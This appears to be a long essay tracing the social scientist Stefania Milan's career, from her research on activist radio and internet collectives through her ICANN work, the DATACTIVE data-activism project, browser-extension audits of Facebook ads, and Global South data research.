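# Stefania Milan's career: from social movement research to critical data studies in Amsterdam

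## Who is Stefania Milan, and what did she do before Amsterdam?

Stefania Milan is an Italian social scientist who studies how digital technology and data affect political participation and government. She has been Professor of Critical Data Studies at the University of Amsterdam since 2022. She joined the university in 2015, after seven years of mostly short posts in Switzerland, Italy, Canada, Hungary and the Netherlands, according to Academia Europaea's entry *Stefania Milan*. She first studied activists who run their own radio stations and internet servers.

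A few terms come up throughout her career. Datafication is the process of turning more and more of social life into data that organisations can store, analyse and act on. Critical data studies is the field that studies data as a product and instrument of power rather than as a neutral record. An ERC grant is money from the European Research Council for one researcher's project. Starting Grants go to early-career researchers, Advanced Grants go to established researchers, and Proof of Concept grants fund follow-up applications of earlier work. Milan has won all three types. The principal investigator is the researcher who leads a funded project and is responsible for it.

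### The doctorate

Milan was an activist before she was an academic. In the interview *Actualize your Imagination as Narrative and as Infrastructure* (2018), she told Raimund Minichbauer that she started out in the social movements of the 1990s and specialised in media activism, which meant telling the movement's story. Sympathetic journalists could pass that story on, but she thought a movement also needed its own channels, and building them became an "obsession", as she put it.

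Milan studied communication sciences at the University of Padova. Between 2003 and 2005 she reported for several media outlets on the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations conference on digital communication and its governance. She also joined a campaign for communication rights that had formed around the summit. She then spent a year at the Stanhope Centre, a communications policy institute in London, according to her biography on the website of DATACTIVE, the project on data and activism she later led in Amsterdam.

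She earned her doctorate at the European University Institute, a postgraduate university in Florence, where she defended her thesis, *Stealing the fire*, on 9 October 2009. Her supervisor was Donatella della Porta, a leading sociologist of social movements, and the other examiners were Rainer Bauböck of the same institute, Robert Hackett of Simon Fraser University and David Snow of the University of California, Irvine. The title refers to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. In a later chapter with the same title, *Stealing the Fire* (2016), Milan compares his theft to activists taking hold of technology to break the monopoly that states, media groups and technology companies have over people's voices.

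Scholars had rarely studied such people. Political scientists and sociologists dominated research on social movements and mostly left communication out. The media scholar Downing (2014) complained in *Social Movements' Media* that this made activists "mute pieces on a chessboard". Researchers of alternative media studied radio stations, newsletters and websites, but they focused on what these outlets published and gave little attention to the people who kept the servers running.

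Milan calls what these people do emancipatory communication practices, by which she means organised efforts to build alternatives to existing media and communication infrastructures. A collective that runs its own platform fits this definition, but someone who uploads a protest video to a commercial platform does not. Her two cases were community radio and radical internet projects. Including the older medium makes it harder to credit the internet with habits that radio activists already had.

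Milan based her approach on that of the Italian sociologist Alberto Melucci. In his view, a movement's members develop a shared sense of "we" as they work and argue together, rather than starting with one, and the researcher's job is to follow how they make sense of what they are doing. Milan applied this to how people mobilise around technical, "expert" issues. She then asked how their organisations reflect the identity they have built around technology, which tactics they choose, and how they link up with other groups.

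Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that provides internet services to other activists, illustrates the link between sense-making and organisation. Providers of this kind offer free email accounts, mailing lists, web space and encryption. In *When Politics and Technology Speak the Same Language* (2012), Milan recounts that in Europe they grew up around squatted social centres, where they first ran internet cafés because few people had a connection at home. The title comes from an activist with Indymedia, a network of do-it-yourself news sites, who described the moment when running a network began to feel like politics. This understanding of technical work as political shapes how the groups organise. A typical group has about half a dozen volunteers, works as a collective of equals and lets nobody speak publicly in its name.

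Milan's best-known distinction is between activist tactics that work "inside", "outside" and "beyond" institutions. European Union law, for example, once required internet providers to keep their users' metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when, for between six months and two years. A group that objected could work inside institutions by joining the consultation and lobbying for a better law, or apply pressure from outside by protesting in the street. Milan told Minichbauer that Autistici/Inventati did neither. Like Nadir in Germany and Riseup in the United States, it decided not to log its users. Some groups of this kind moved their servers to countries where the law did not apply, such as Iceland. These activists acted beyond institutions by building something the rule did not cover, instead of trying to change the rule.

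In her thesis, Milan writes that activists mobilise "supposedly" independently of the political process. The qualifier seems right in the Iceland case, where a collective shipped its machines abroad because of a European directive, so its response to the directive determined where it kept them.

[Correction: the last sentence above contains a slip and should begin "The hedge seems right, since a collective that ships its machines abroad..."]

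Primavera De Filippi, a legal scholar, defends these "beyonders" in a passage on the P2P Foundation's *Social Movements and their Technologies* page. She argues that they put indirect pressure on institutions by building a working alternative, and that institutions have to adjust to keep their position. She names no institution that adjusted, and the pressure must depend partly on size. Riseup, one of the larger providers, was large for a volunteer project but very small compared with a commercial provider. In 2012 it hosted about 50,000 email accounts, and its mailing lists had more than a million subscribers.

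Groups can also move from "beyond" to "inside". The organisers of Radio Mutiny, a pirate station in the United States, did not care about being legal until they realised that migrants without papers, whom they wanted to serve, were afraid to come near it. They became the Prometheus Radio Project and lobbied the federal communications regulator, and in 2011 President Obama signed a law that opened the way for more low-power local stations.

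Milan's last question in the thesis was whether all this amounted to a transnational social movement. She answered by calling collective action on media and communication a "karst movement", after the rivers in limestone country that run underground for long stretches and then surface. Such action stays out of sight until conditions favour it, for instance when a policy window opens or after an episode of repression.

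The history Milan set out in 2012 fits the karst image fairly well. In 1984 a group of large non-governmental organisations agreed to network their computers over telephone lines, and in 1988 activist networks in London and the United States built their own transatlantic link. Few outsiders noticed. In 1999 protesters against the World Trade Organization in Seattle set up the first Indymedia site, where anyone could publish without an editor, and by 2002 there were 89 such centres on six continents. The karst image is hard to refute, since any quiet decade can count as the river running underground. It needs evidence that the same networks survive between the bursts, and Milan offers some, as several networks from the 1980s were still operating when she wrote.

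### The book and its reviewers

The thesis became the book *Social movements and their technologies*, which Palgrave Macmillan published in 2013 and reissued in paperback in 2016. The chapters follow the order of the argument, from identity through organisation and tactics to the karst river. The book also has a chapter on three decades of earlier activism and an appendix on the methods of "engaged research". In an excerpt that The Living Library reprinted, Milan explains that infrastructure still matters when anyone can post for free because the platforms belong to corporations that put profit ahead of participation or social justice.

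The publisher's page for *Social Movements and Their Technologies* quotes favorable reviews. In *Mobilization*, Todd Wolfson called the book an important contribution and thought it suited advanced undergraduates. A reviewer in *Journalism and Mass Communication Quarterly* was convinced by Milan's central claim, that scholars can study this activism as a social movement in its own right. Publishers choose extracts to sell books, though, and two of the warmest endorsements on the page come from della Porta, who supervised Milan's thesis, and Ron Deibert, who supervised her postdoctoral work.

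Akser (2015), who reviewed the book for *New Media & Society*, says Milan treats emancipatory communication practices as a function of technological development, which then changes political culture. This differs a little from Milan's own definition, which begins with people organising to build technology. She does not seem to have answered her reviewers in print, but in 2018 she qualified the book's account herself. She said that activists in Occupy and the Arab Spring, the big protests of the years just before the book came out, had shown very little interest in autonomous infrastructure and had mostly used commercial platforms, especially Facebook.

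### Studying people who do not want to be studied

Much of this research depended on interviews with people who distrusted researchers. Milan worked through the problem with Arne Hintz, another media activist turned academic and her most frequent co-author in these years. Their essay *Social Science is Police Science* (2010) takes its title from an activist's explanation of why their group used to refuse all surveys and interviews. The worry was that a published account of a group's size, working habits and alliances could help anyone who wanted to shut it down.

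Activists also objected that academics built careers on their stories and often disappeared once they had their material. They complained that researchers were paid for interviews that activists gave in their free time, and that interviewing one member alone broke up a group that saw itself as a collective.

Hintz and Milan advise researchers to expect weeks or months of correspondence before asking their first real question. Researchers should offer encrypted email and use an address from a non-commercial provider. They can send one question a week, so that the group can discuss it at its regular meeting and answer together. They should ask questions whose answers the activists can use, and discuss early on what each side will gain. Before publishing, they should disguise the groups as well as the individuals, and consider whether describing tactics or connections could do harm. Milan had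 already done some of this in *Digital emancipatory practices as 'protest by doing'* (2009), where she gave one internet collective the pseudonym "Prometheus" (unrelated to the radio project).

A researcher who follows this advice by adopting the activists' tools, sharing their values and letting them help shape the questions will get better access, but may find it harder to write something the activists dislike. Hintz and Milan only partly address this problem. They ask for constant self-criticism and a mix of interviews, documents and observation, which helps, but the same researcher still makes the judgements. Milan returned to the subject in a chapter on the ethics of social movement research for a methods handbook that della Porta edited in 2014.

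### From Lucerne to Tilburg

Milan's first regular teaching was at the University of Lucerne, where she lectured part-time from 2008 to 2010 and won a teaching award for a course on the governance and democratisation of global media. In 2009 and 2010 she also worked at the European University Institute's Robert Schuman Centre. Academia Europaea lists her as a project manager there, but her own biography lists her as a research fellow. In September 2010 she went to McGill University in Montreal as a visiting scholar for a few months. Hintz was a postdoctoral fellow there around that time. From January to July 2011 she was a visiting professor of political communication at the Central European University in Budapest.

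Milan worked beyond her specialism in this period. She wrote the fourth edition of *Media/Society*, a textbook on media industries, images and audiences, with the American sociologists David Croteau and William Hoynes. It was published in July 2011. She also studied "outside" protest in an article with della Porta and three colleagues on the political attitudes of people at three street demonstrations in Italy. The article appeared in *Mobilization* in 2012.

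Milan's next post, which mattered more for her later work, was a postdoctoral fellowship in 2011 and 2012 at the Citizen Lab, Deibert's research group on digital security and human rights at the University of Toronto. She planned to study how the values of activists and developers shape the technology they build. But by then the activists making news were Anonymous, a loose online community that knocked websites offline in support of the whistle-blowing site WikiLeaks and other causes. Unlike Autistici/Inventati, Anonymous had no stable membership and maintained no servers for others. In her 2012 paper, Milan described this wave of activism as "virtual, distributed, and individualized".

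She was ambivalent about the new activism. Older hackers regarded closing down any website as censorship, whoever owned it, and she granted that the new activism might lack accountability. She still thought that states should tolerate some hit-and-run disruption as a form of participation by people who had lost faith in representative politics. In 2013 she developed the theme in a chapter on WikiLeaks, Anonymous and "protesting in the cloud", for a book that Hintz co-edited. The title borrows "cloud" from computing, where it means services that run on distant machines. The chapter also discusses "the exercise of individuality", whereas her thesis had focused on collectives.

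Milan began to write about data at about this time. The 2012 paper describes activists who were building alternatives to commercial social networks, partly to give users back control of their data. One of the developers told a conference that surveillance was the main problem in the political economy of information capitalism. Milan's thesis had dealt with who owns the channel, and her work now also covered what the owner records.

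Milan was Assistant Professor of Data Journalism at Tilburg University, in the Netherlands, from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 she founded the Data J Lab, a research lab for analysing big data. The lab is inactive, according to her University of Amsterdam profile, *Prof. dr. S. (Stefania) Milan*.

### Inside ICANN

In 2012 and 2013, while she was writing about people who ignore institutions, Milan represented Italy on the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers. ICANN coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses, and governments advise it through the committee. Milan served there as an adviser to Francesco Profumo, the education and research minister in Mario Monti's technocratic cabinet. She also drafted a charter of internet principles for the ministry, ran public consultations and wrote the guidelines for holding them.

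She presented the charter in Toronto, at a conference of ICANN's Non-Commercial Users Constituency, which represents people and organisations that use domain names for non-commercial purposes. After leaving the government role, she joined the constituency. On 12 November 2013 she nominated herself for its executive committee in a message headed *NCUC Election 2013*. In her candidate statement of 4 December, *NCUC 2013 Election*, she wrote that policy might seem "boring" compared with activism, but that it sets the limits on what people can do with technology, and she wanted the hackers and activists at the fringes to have a say in it. The radio activists of the Prometheus project had reached much the same conclusion.

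ICANN's *Non-Commercial Users* page lists her as the committee's member for Europe in 2013–2014, and she still held the seat when the constituency called its next election in November 2014. When she stood again, she wrote in her statement on ICANN's *Position* page that keeping the website running had taken most of her effort in the first year and left hardly any for policy.

In an ICANN declaration of interests dated 26 January 2014, Milan (2014) names Tilburg as her employer, which fits the timeline. Another of her ICANN declarations is dated 19 March 2014 but names the University of Amsterdam and the DATACTIVE grant. She did not win that grant until December 2014 or start at Amsterdam until 2015, so somebody must have updated the text without changing the date.

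She took on her most senior role at ICANN after moving to Amsterdam. In September 2015, the non-commercial members elected her to the council that manages policy on generic domain names such as .com. Her two-year term began on 22 October, according to ICANN's *Elections 2015* page. Niels ten Oever, a colleague on DATACTIVE, had nominated her. In *Results of NCSG elections for GNSO Council*, Bladel (2017) announced that she would step down at the Abu Dhabi meeting later that year.

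The experience left her with mixed feelings about government by open participation. Speaking to Minichbauer, she gave ICANN credit for letting anyone join its mailing lists and attend its meetings. But she called participation "a bit of an illusion" when industry sends full-time lobbyists and people like her fit the work around their jobs. Her example was WHOIS, the public database of contact details for people who register domain names. Civil society groups wanted to protect registrants' privacy, because an activist whose home address is online can be attacked there. Law enforcement and much of the industry wanted as much detail as they could get.

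## What did the DATACTIVE project set out to do, and what did it find?

Milan started at the University of Amsterdam as an assistant professor and brought her ERC Starting Grant with her. In 2017 she became Associate Professor of New Media and Digital Culture. That year she also took a second, part-time post as Associate Professor (II) of Media Innovation at the University of Oslo. The University of Amsterdam dates the Oslo post to 2017–2018, but other accounts give 2022 as the end date, and it is unclear which is right.

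The 1.5 million euro grant paid for DATACTIVE, which ran until June 2021. Milan set out to study how citizens resist mass data collection by technical means, how social movements use big data to bring about social change, and how this activism affects civil society across borders, especially the networks that link campaigners in different countries. The first question continued her earlier work, since a collective that refuses to log its users is already resisting data collection. The second was newer to her, because the activists in her thesis and first book built channels of communication and rarely analysed data.

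### How the team worked

The team interviewed more than 250 people, including human rights defenders, software developers and policy advocates, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, the project's final report on CORDIS, the European Union's research database. Team members also observed activists at training sessions and events such as the Internet Freedom Festival. The team studied the tools that activists use against surveillance, including Qubes, an operating system that keeps a user's activities in separate compartments so that one infected program cannot reach the rest.

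For data mining, the DATACTIVE team used BigBang, a program that downloads mailing-list archives and searches them for keywords. The computer scientist Sebastian Benthall started BigBang, and the team helped develop it and used it to follow how people at ICANN discussed human rights. The team also ran its own email, mailing lists and cloud storage, much as the radical internet groups in Milan's thesis did.

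### Resisting data and using it

Data activism is civil society's political engagement with mass data collection. Milan developed the concept with Lonneke van der Velden, a researcher on the team. In *The Alternative Epistemologies of Data Activism* (2016), they distinguish a reactive form, which resists data collection, from a proactive form, which uses data for social change. People who encrypt their messages to prevent interceptors from reading them practice the reactive form. Eliot Higgins is an example of the proactive form. In 2012, as an unemployed finance worker in Britain, he began identifying weapons in YouTube videos of the Syrian war. Two years later he founded Bellingcat, a platform for self-taught investigators who use publicly available material.

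Milan and van der Velden use one label for hiding data and exploiting it, although the two can seem like opposites. They argue that both are responses to datafication, and that activists move back and forth along a continuum between them. One of their examples, a mobile app from the Guardian Project called CameraV, supports this because a witness can use it to produce and protect data at the same time. The app stores extra data about each image so that the footage might serve as evidence in court, and it encrypts the footage on the phone.

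They also concede that the idea is not entirely new. Hacktivists already used technical skill for political ends but mostly targeted networks and code, whereas data activists also intervene in information and knowledge. "Statactivists" already used statistics to criticise governments. Milan and van der Velden think their term is broader because it includes people who see datafication as a risk.

This breadth makes examples of data activism easy to find, but it also makes it hard to say what doesn't count. They define big data by the complexity of the task, meaning work that people need software to do, rather than by the size of the dataset. By that standard, a neighbourhood group with a spreadsheet could qualify.

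Milan drew a second distinction with Davide Beraldo, another member of the team. *From data politics to the contentious politics of data* (2019) examines grassroots initiatives that interfere with the dominant uses of data or hijack them. Data can be the "stake" in such a struggle, which is what people are fighting over, or part of its "repertoire", the set of tools they fight with. The campaigners behind Reclaim Your Face, a European petition against facial recognition, treat data as a stake, while Higgins uses it as a tool.

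This distinction is separate from the one between reactive and proactive data activism. Alaveteli, for instance, is software for websites where citizens can publicly request information from government bodies. Someone who uses it to obtain spending records is a proactive data activist, but the records are the stake until the government releases them and a tool afterwards.

### Do activists know things differently?

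Milan and van der Velden's most ambitious claim is that data activists produce their own ways of knowing. They borrow the term "epistemic cultures" from sociologists' studies of laboratories, which found that sciences differ in how they create and check knowledge. They argue that big data comes with its own theory of knowledge, which presents a quantified picture of the world as neutral and makes other pictures harder to imagine. But somebody always chooses what to count and how to present it, so activists who make different choices can offer a rival picture.

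Kazansky, Torres and colleagues (2019), in *Data for the Social Good*, describe a case that helps test this claim. A boat carrying 72 people left Libya during the NATO-led intervention there, ran out of fuel and drifted for two weeks before washing back to the Libyan coast. Most of the passengers died. The survivors said ships and helicopters had made contact but had not helped. Researchers at Forensic Oceanography, a group that investigates deaths and border policing at sea, used public databases on sea traffic to show that ships, including military vessels, had been close by. Advocates then used this evidence in legal petitions against NATO member states.

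The investigators asked a question that the people who normally monitor the sea had not asked, and they turned surveillance technology on the authorities. But they had to meet a conventional standard of proof for a court to accept their evidence. Cases like this support the claim that activists choose different questions and take a different side, but give less support to the stronger claim that they have an alternative epistemology. The 2016 article is also theoretical and dates from early in the project, and Milan and van der Velden call it a "foretaste" of a research agenda.

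It is also unclear how far data activism reaches beyond experts. On the DATACTIVE website page *the project*, the team wrote that data activism grows out of hacker and open-source circles but overcomes their elitism by involving ordinary users. Milan and van der Velden were more careful, writing that it "might progressively appeal" to people beyond the experts. The interviews cannot show whether it does, because the team mainly sought out people who were already professionals or committed activists.

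Lina Dencik, a media scholar at Cardiff University, raised a related problem in a special issue on data activism that Milan and van der Velden edited for the philosophy journal *Krisis*. Dencik (2018) argues in *Surveillance Realism and the Politics of Imagination* that people can be uneasy about surveillance and still come to see it as inevitable. If so, better encryption tools will not help much, because most people will see no point in using them. The editors wrote in their introduction that campaigners and hackers were already offering a "myriad" of alternatives. That answers the charge that no alternatives exist, but it does not explain how people resigned to surveillance would come to adopt one.

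### What the project found

The team's final report is more specific about activities than findings. It reports more than 250 talks and four special journal issues, but describes in general terms how the project "contributes" to research and public debate. CORDIS's *Civil rights and wrongs*, an article for general readers published after the project ended, gives more concrete findings. It describes a widening divide between people who appear in official records and the "data poor" who do not. This divide became the centre of Milan's work on the pandemic. The article also reports that citizens in countries such as Brazil used open data to challenge their government's inaction on Covid-19, and that grassroots groups were increasingly resisting facial recognition. Milan told CORDIS that she wanted different data activist initiatives to explore how they could complement one another, which suggests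 that they were not yet doing much of this.

Individual researchers produced narrower work, listed on CORDIS's *Data activism* page. Becky Kazansky studied how people resist surveillance by "threat modelling", or working out in advance who might attack them and how. Guillén Torres studied the other side of proactive activism, the everyday ways in which public institutions in Mexico resist requests for information. These studies add activists' responses to possible future harms and institutions' responses to activists, which the original pair of categories leaves out.

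Kersti Wissenbach wrote about power among activists who build civic technology across borders. Niels ten Oever studied how human rights enter the design of internet infrastructure, and he and Milan later took this research further together. Wissenbach's and ten Oever's work relates to the project's third question, about transnational civil society, but the final report does not directly answer that question. When restating it, the report also leaves out the original reference to advocacy networks.

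### Research with activists

Studying activists' methods led the team to question its own. In November 2017 it held a two-day event in Amsterdam for academics and practitioners, which led to the 2019 chapter by Kazansky and colleagues. They argue for "data-activist research", which combines academic methods and activists' techniques with involvement in the community concerned. They say researchers and activists should work out the questions together from the start, so that the research is done "with" people rather than just "about" them.

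The chapter also describes the Syrian Archive, which preserves videos and other evidence of human rights violations by all sides in the war before online platforms delete them. Its staff have verified more than a million entries, but they leave out some sensitive material and still struggle to get consent from people who appear in the footage. Another example is Alaveteli, software that groups in 25 countries have used to set up websites. The software is much the same everywhere, but success depends on local politics and on whether the technical people find allies such as journalists and advocacy groups.

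Kazansky and colleagues end with nine ethical guidelines. Several develop the advice that Milan and Hintz gave in 2010, including one that researchers should let participants see and discuss the results. Others deal with problems that large datasets create. Kazansky and colleagues advise researchers to consider whether public material is still sensitive, and whether to collect it at all. They also advise looking beyond the best-known experts when choosing whom to interview.

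Under the first guideline, researchers should make a positive difference for the community, beyond the usual rule of not harming participants. This makes it harder for them to stay independent, a problem the 2010 advice had only partly addressed. Public data eases the problem somewhat, because a sceptic can check the shipping records in the Libyan case, whatever the investigators' sympathies, but cannot check a confidential interview.

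Using BigBang tested the team's own principles, because it is a tool for the kind of mass data collection that the project criticised. The team decided it could use ICANN's mailing lists, since ICANN does much of its work in the open, but only after drawing up conditions for acceptable use. Milan and ten Oever had both been active at ICANN, so they were also studying a community they belonged to.

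### Recording what Facebook shows

The team came closest to practising data activism itself in Algorithms Exposed, or ALEX, a spin-off that began in December 2018 with an ERC Proof of Concept grant of 150,000 euros. ALEX dealt with the algorithms that decide which posts each person sees on social media. The companies keep these algorithms secret, and the few earlier audits had relied on data the companies supplied. Milan's team wanted to collect the data from users instead.

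The tool for this was facebook.tracking.exposed, or fbtrex, a browser extension that Claudio Agosti started in 2016. Agosti became a research associate at DATACTIVE and worked with Beraldo and Milan on ways to use it in research. Volunteers install the extension, which copies the posts Facebook displays in their News Feeds. A central website then pools the copies, as Facebook Tracking Exposed's *Privacy Statement* (2019) explains.

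Researchers can learn little from a single feed, because nobody outside Facebook knows which posts the algorithm left out. They can learn more by comparing feeds. If two accounts follow the same pages and open Facebook at the same time but are shown different posts, the difference is likely to come from Facebook's selection. Researchers can make the comparison cleaner with "sock puppets", dummy accounts whose behaviour they control. Beraldo wrote a working paper in 2019 on how to use fbtrex in experiments on filter bubbles, the idea that algorithms keep showing people what they already agree with.

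By the end of the grant, the team had working versions of the extension for YouTube and Amazon as well as Facebook, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. The team had also produced analysis notebooks for researchers, a simpler dashboard for people who wanted to monitor their own feeds, and teaching materials on personalisation. The grant also required the team to test whether ALEX could support itself by selling customised software and advice, so Jeroen de Vos analysed the competition.

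### The 2021 Dutch election

The largest published test of the ALEX software took place around the Dutch general election of March 2021. The University of Amsterdam worked with the newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the polling company I&O Research to find out which political advertisements people saw on Facebook and whether these affected their vote. Six days before the count, Beraldo, Milan and colleagues (2021) presented the project in *Political advertising exposed* and discussed the difficulty of studying targeted advertising. De Vos and Agosti were among the eleven contributors.

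The volunteers installed a special version of the extension. It recorded their Facebook user IDs, when they refreshed the News Feed, the time and position of each post, and the code of every advertisement, according to Algorithm Exposed's *Privacy policy for ALEX*. It did not read private messages. The volunteers also answered surveys in January, February and early March, and again the day after the election.

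Chu, Vliegenthart and colleagues published the main results in *Do Online Ads Sway Voters?* (2023). Milan was not an author. Of the 781 people surveyed, 596 installed the extension, and 505 used it long enough to be included in the analysis. Together they received 8,703 political advertisements. The researchers identified these by comparing the advertisers with those in Facebook's public library of political advertising and then sorting them by hand.

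The researchers compared voters' choices across parties and survey waves to see whether people who had received more advertisements from a party were more likely to choose it, allowing for their choice in the previous wave. Each extra advertisement was associated with 8.4 per cent higher odds of voting for the party. The difference is small in absolute terms, since a voter's predicted chance of choosing a given party was 0.8 per cent with no advertisements and would be about 1.2 per cent with five. The association was stronger among people who knew less about politics or were less confident about managing their privacy online. New parties did not benefit more than established ones, but they advertised so little that the researchers could easily have missed a difference.

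Chu and colleagues treat the association as an effect of the advertisements, which is plausible given the timing and the control for earlier choices. But parties and Facebook do not distribute advertisements at random. Somebody who is starting to favour a party may visit its page, therefore receive more of its advertisements, and then vote for it. The study cannot rule this out because it did not measure targeting.

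The sample was also unusual. About 60 per cent of the participants were men, 63 per cent had a degree, and almost a third were over 65, compared with a tenth of Dutch Facebook users. One participant received 1,102 political advertisements, about an eighth of the total, and affected the results so strongly that the researchers left that person out. The extension worked only on computers, while nearly all Facebook users also use the site on a phone, so the study missed much of what the participants saw.

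CORDIS described this work as research on the effects of Facebook's personalisation algorithms on the election. The published analysis is narrower and measures how exposure to advertisements relates to voting. It cannot show whether an advertisement reached someone because a party chose that audience or because Facebook's software did.

### How much can such an audit do?

This kind of extension records what the algorithm delivers, but researchers have to infer its rules. It also depends on Facebook more than the ALEX team had hoped. The Dutch researchers collected the advertisements independently but used Facebook's library to decide which ones were political.

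Consent is also difficult, because the volunteers agreed to take part but the people whose public posts appeared in their feeds did not. According to the privacy policy, people who mark a Facebook post as public allow anyone to use it. That is hard to reconcile with the team's own guideline against treating everything public as free to collect. The extension reduced the problem by saving the full code of advertisements only.

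Facebook tries to stop programs from copying its pages, so Agosti and the other developers had to keep adapting fbtrex to get around its defences. They did this for about five years and stopped maintaining the software at the end of 2021, according to Tracking Exposed, the wider project that grew out of fbtrex. Tracking Exposed became AI Forensics in 2023.

Independent checks are still needed. Facebook's owner, Meta, later banned advertising about politics, elections and social issues in the European Union because it considered new EU transparency rules "unworkable". Dutch News' *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"* reports that researchers still found such advertisements on its platforms. Researchers who rely on Meta's labels will miss any political advertisement that Meta fails to recognise.

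### Contentious data

DATACTIVE opened in September 2016 with a workshop called "Contentious Data", and Milan and Beraldo kept the name for a project that continued after the grant ended. In 2024 they edited a special issue of *Social Movement Studies* with Cristina Flesher Fominaya, a scholar of social movements at Aarhus University. Routledge then republished it as a book, *Contentious Data in Movement*, which appeared online that December. Flesher Fominaya is the first-named editor.

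The book has an introduction and ten chapters. Milan had once complained that researchers of social movements left communication out, and the book makes a similar case for including data. The opening chapter argues that data is more than a tool that movements use. Other chapters cover activists who try to make algorithms work in their favour, neighbourhood campaigns against digital capitalism, and Russian volunteers who map traffic accidents.

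Two of the subjects do not fit easily with the original concept. One chapter covers Hong Kong, where both protesters and government supporters developed data strategies, including doxing (publishing someone's personal details to expose them to harassment). Milan and van der Velden had defined data activism by its critical attitude to datafication. Government supporters who dox protesters may not have that attitude, but they are also ordinary citizens using data for a political cause. Another chapter is about how datafication can demobilise movements, a possibility that gets little attention in the 2016 article, which focuses on what people can do with data.

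## Why did she turn to the Global South and to people missing from data?

While DATACTIVE was under way, Milan came to think that research on datafication drew on too small a part of the world. She worked on this problem with Emiliano Treré, a media scholar at Cardiff University who had taught in Mexico and studied how people in Latin America resist algorithms. On 15 July 2017 they brought together about 50 academics and activists in Cartagena, Colombia, to ask what datafication looks like "upside down". DATACTIVE helped pay for the event.

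They gave their reasons that October in *Big Data from the South*, the first post on the blog of the Big Data from the South Initiative. They wrote that critical research on data had mostly developed in Silicon Valley, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in northern Europe, although most people live outside the West. They wanted to know how datafication works in countries with fragile democracies and weak economies. They also had personal reasons. Both had moved north because of what they called the "malaise" of Italian research, and both had worked in southern countries. They admitted that they were still writing from a privileged position.

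Anita Say Chan, a scholar at the University of Illinois, helped launch the network and edit the blog, which accepted posts in any language. Three conference panels in Barcelona and a two-day workshop in Amsterdam followed in 2018, according to DATACTIVE's *Big Data from the South* page. When the University of Amsterdam announced Milan's professorship in 2022, she said the network had more than 400 researchers and practitioners. People could join the discussion through a mailing list, so the figure probably reflects the network's reach more than its activity.

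### Data universalism

Data universalism is the assumption that datafication works the same way everywhere. *Big Data from the South(s)* (Milan and Treré, 2019) adapts the idea from Chan, who had studied efforts to bring digital networks to Peru. She found that people there did much more than copy the future that Silicon Valley imagined, and she called the belief that they would only copy it "digital universalism". Milan and Treré think many studies of data, including critical ones, make a similar mistake by taking wealthy democracies as their model and treating technology as if it operated outside history and local politics.

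One of their counterexamples is the Mapuche, an indigenous people in Chile. Drones and radar are used to monitor Mapuche communities that oppose companies' use of their land. Another is the undocumented migrants whose details are entered into biometric databases when they cross Europe's borders. The second example is in the geographical North, which is why Milan and Treré write of "Souths" in the plural. They use "South" to mean both a region and any place where people suffer discrimination or resist it.

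They warn readers not to romanticise these places. Indigenous knowledge has its own contradictions, and people in the South often use technology much as people in the North do. Researchers therefore have to look for differences rather than assume them.

They advise starting with people rather than data. They take this from Jesús Martín-Barbero, a Spanish-Colombian scholar who in the 1980s turned from studying media institutions to studying what people made of the media in homes, squares and bars. Their article introduces a special issue of *Television & New Media* that includes an example from Argentina, where the #NiUnaMenos movement is associated with a database of gender violence built from the bottom up. A researcher who began with official systems could easily miss this database.

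Milan and Treré also want researchers to connect data systems to the history of colonialism, and to involve communities in the research from start to finish, as Milan had been advising since her work with Hintz. They ask researchers to take seriously the different ways people imagine data, partly in response to Dencik's argument that people come to see surveillance as inevitable. Groups at the margins may already imagine alternatives, although Milan and Treré concede that imagining them is sometimes not enough.

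The article works better as a warning than as a theory. Milan and Treré themselves say that it raises more questions than it answers. Their case would have been easier to test if they had taken a particular Western theory of datafication and shown where it fails in, say, Chile or India.

### Is "the South" too broad?

The special issue closed with *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship*, a commentary by Segura and Waisbord (2019), two scholars of Latin American media movements. They cautioned against assuming that people in the South must relate to data differently from people in the North, and against treating the South as having a fixed essence. They divided Latin American data activism into "social data activism" and "data rights activism". This looks close to the distinction Milan and Beraldo drew in Amsterdam between using data as a tool and fighting over it, so at least one idea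 from the North may also apply in Latin America.

Milan and Treré had accepted much of this in advance, conceding in a note that a plural definition can create "false equivalences" between different kinds of oppression. But the problem is too big to address in a note. Their definition covers people who resist injustice as well as people who suffer it, so a well-paid privacy campaigner in Berlin and a Mapuche farmer could both count as part of the South, and a reader would then learn very little about either of them from the term.

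The definition may also leave people out. *Beyond extraction*, a 2024 article in *New Media & Society*, objects to accounts that treat the Global South only as a source of data and cheap digital labour. It describes people and organisations there who collect, refine and analyse data for local markets. Milan and Treré would welcome the attention to what people do for themselves. But a local data business in the geographic South is not obviously resisting anything, so it fits awkwardly into a definition of the South as a metaphor for resistance.

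### The data poor

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people could die because they were missing from data. Governments and newspapers followed the virus through counts of cases, tests and deaths. In *The Rise of the Data Poor*, Milan and Treré (2020) asked whom those counts left out. Earlier debates about data divides had mostly concerned who owns data and who can analyse it. Milan and Treré's "data poor" have a more basic problem, because policies based on official data may miss them.

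The essay describes two versions of the problem. In low-income countries, the state may lack reliable population statistics and enough tests. It may then decide that it has no problem because it has no data, or borrow a model designed for a different society. African countries closed part of this gap quickly. Only two countries in the World Health Organization's Africa region could test for the virus at the start of the outbreak, but 44 could by mid-May 2020.

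Data poverty also exists in rich countries, among homeless people, sex workers and others in the informal economy, who were often missing from official records and therefore from relief schemes. The essay is more precise than the 2019 article because it separates these cases. A weak statistics office needs money and training, whereas a sex worker may have good reasons for staying out of the records.

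One of the essay's examples, however, shows that being counted does not guarantee help. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, had figures but disregarded them, dismissing the pandemic as "hysteria" while the death toll was rising.

Milan and Treré also describe what people did for themselves. Women's collectives in Mexico handed out food and medicine, and activists in China recorded the outbreak on GitHub, a site for sharing software, to get around censorship. Milan and Treré present these efforts as partial relief and do not try to measure how many people they reached.

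Milan wrote a companion essay on her own, *Techno-solutionism and the standard human in the making of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). Critics use "techno-solutionism" to mean the habit of treating a social problem as one that technology can fix. She argues that medical research and consumer technology during the pandemic both assumed a "standard human". In her account, laboratory testing relied too much on "whiteness", and the technology overlooked inequality. For example, a contact-tracing app is no use to a person without a smartphone.

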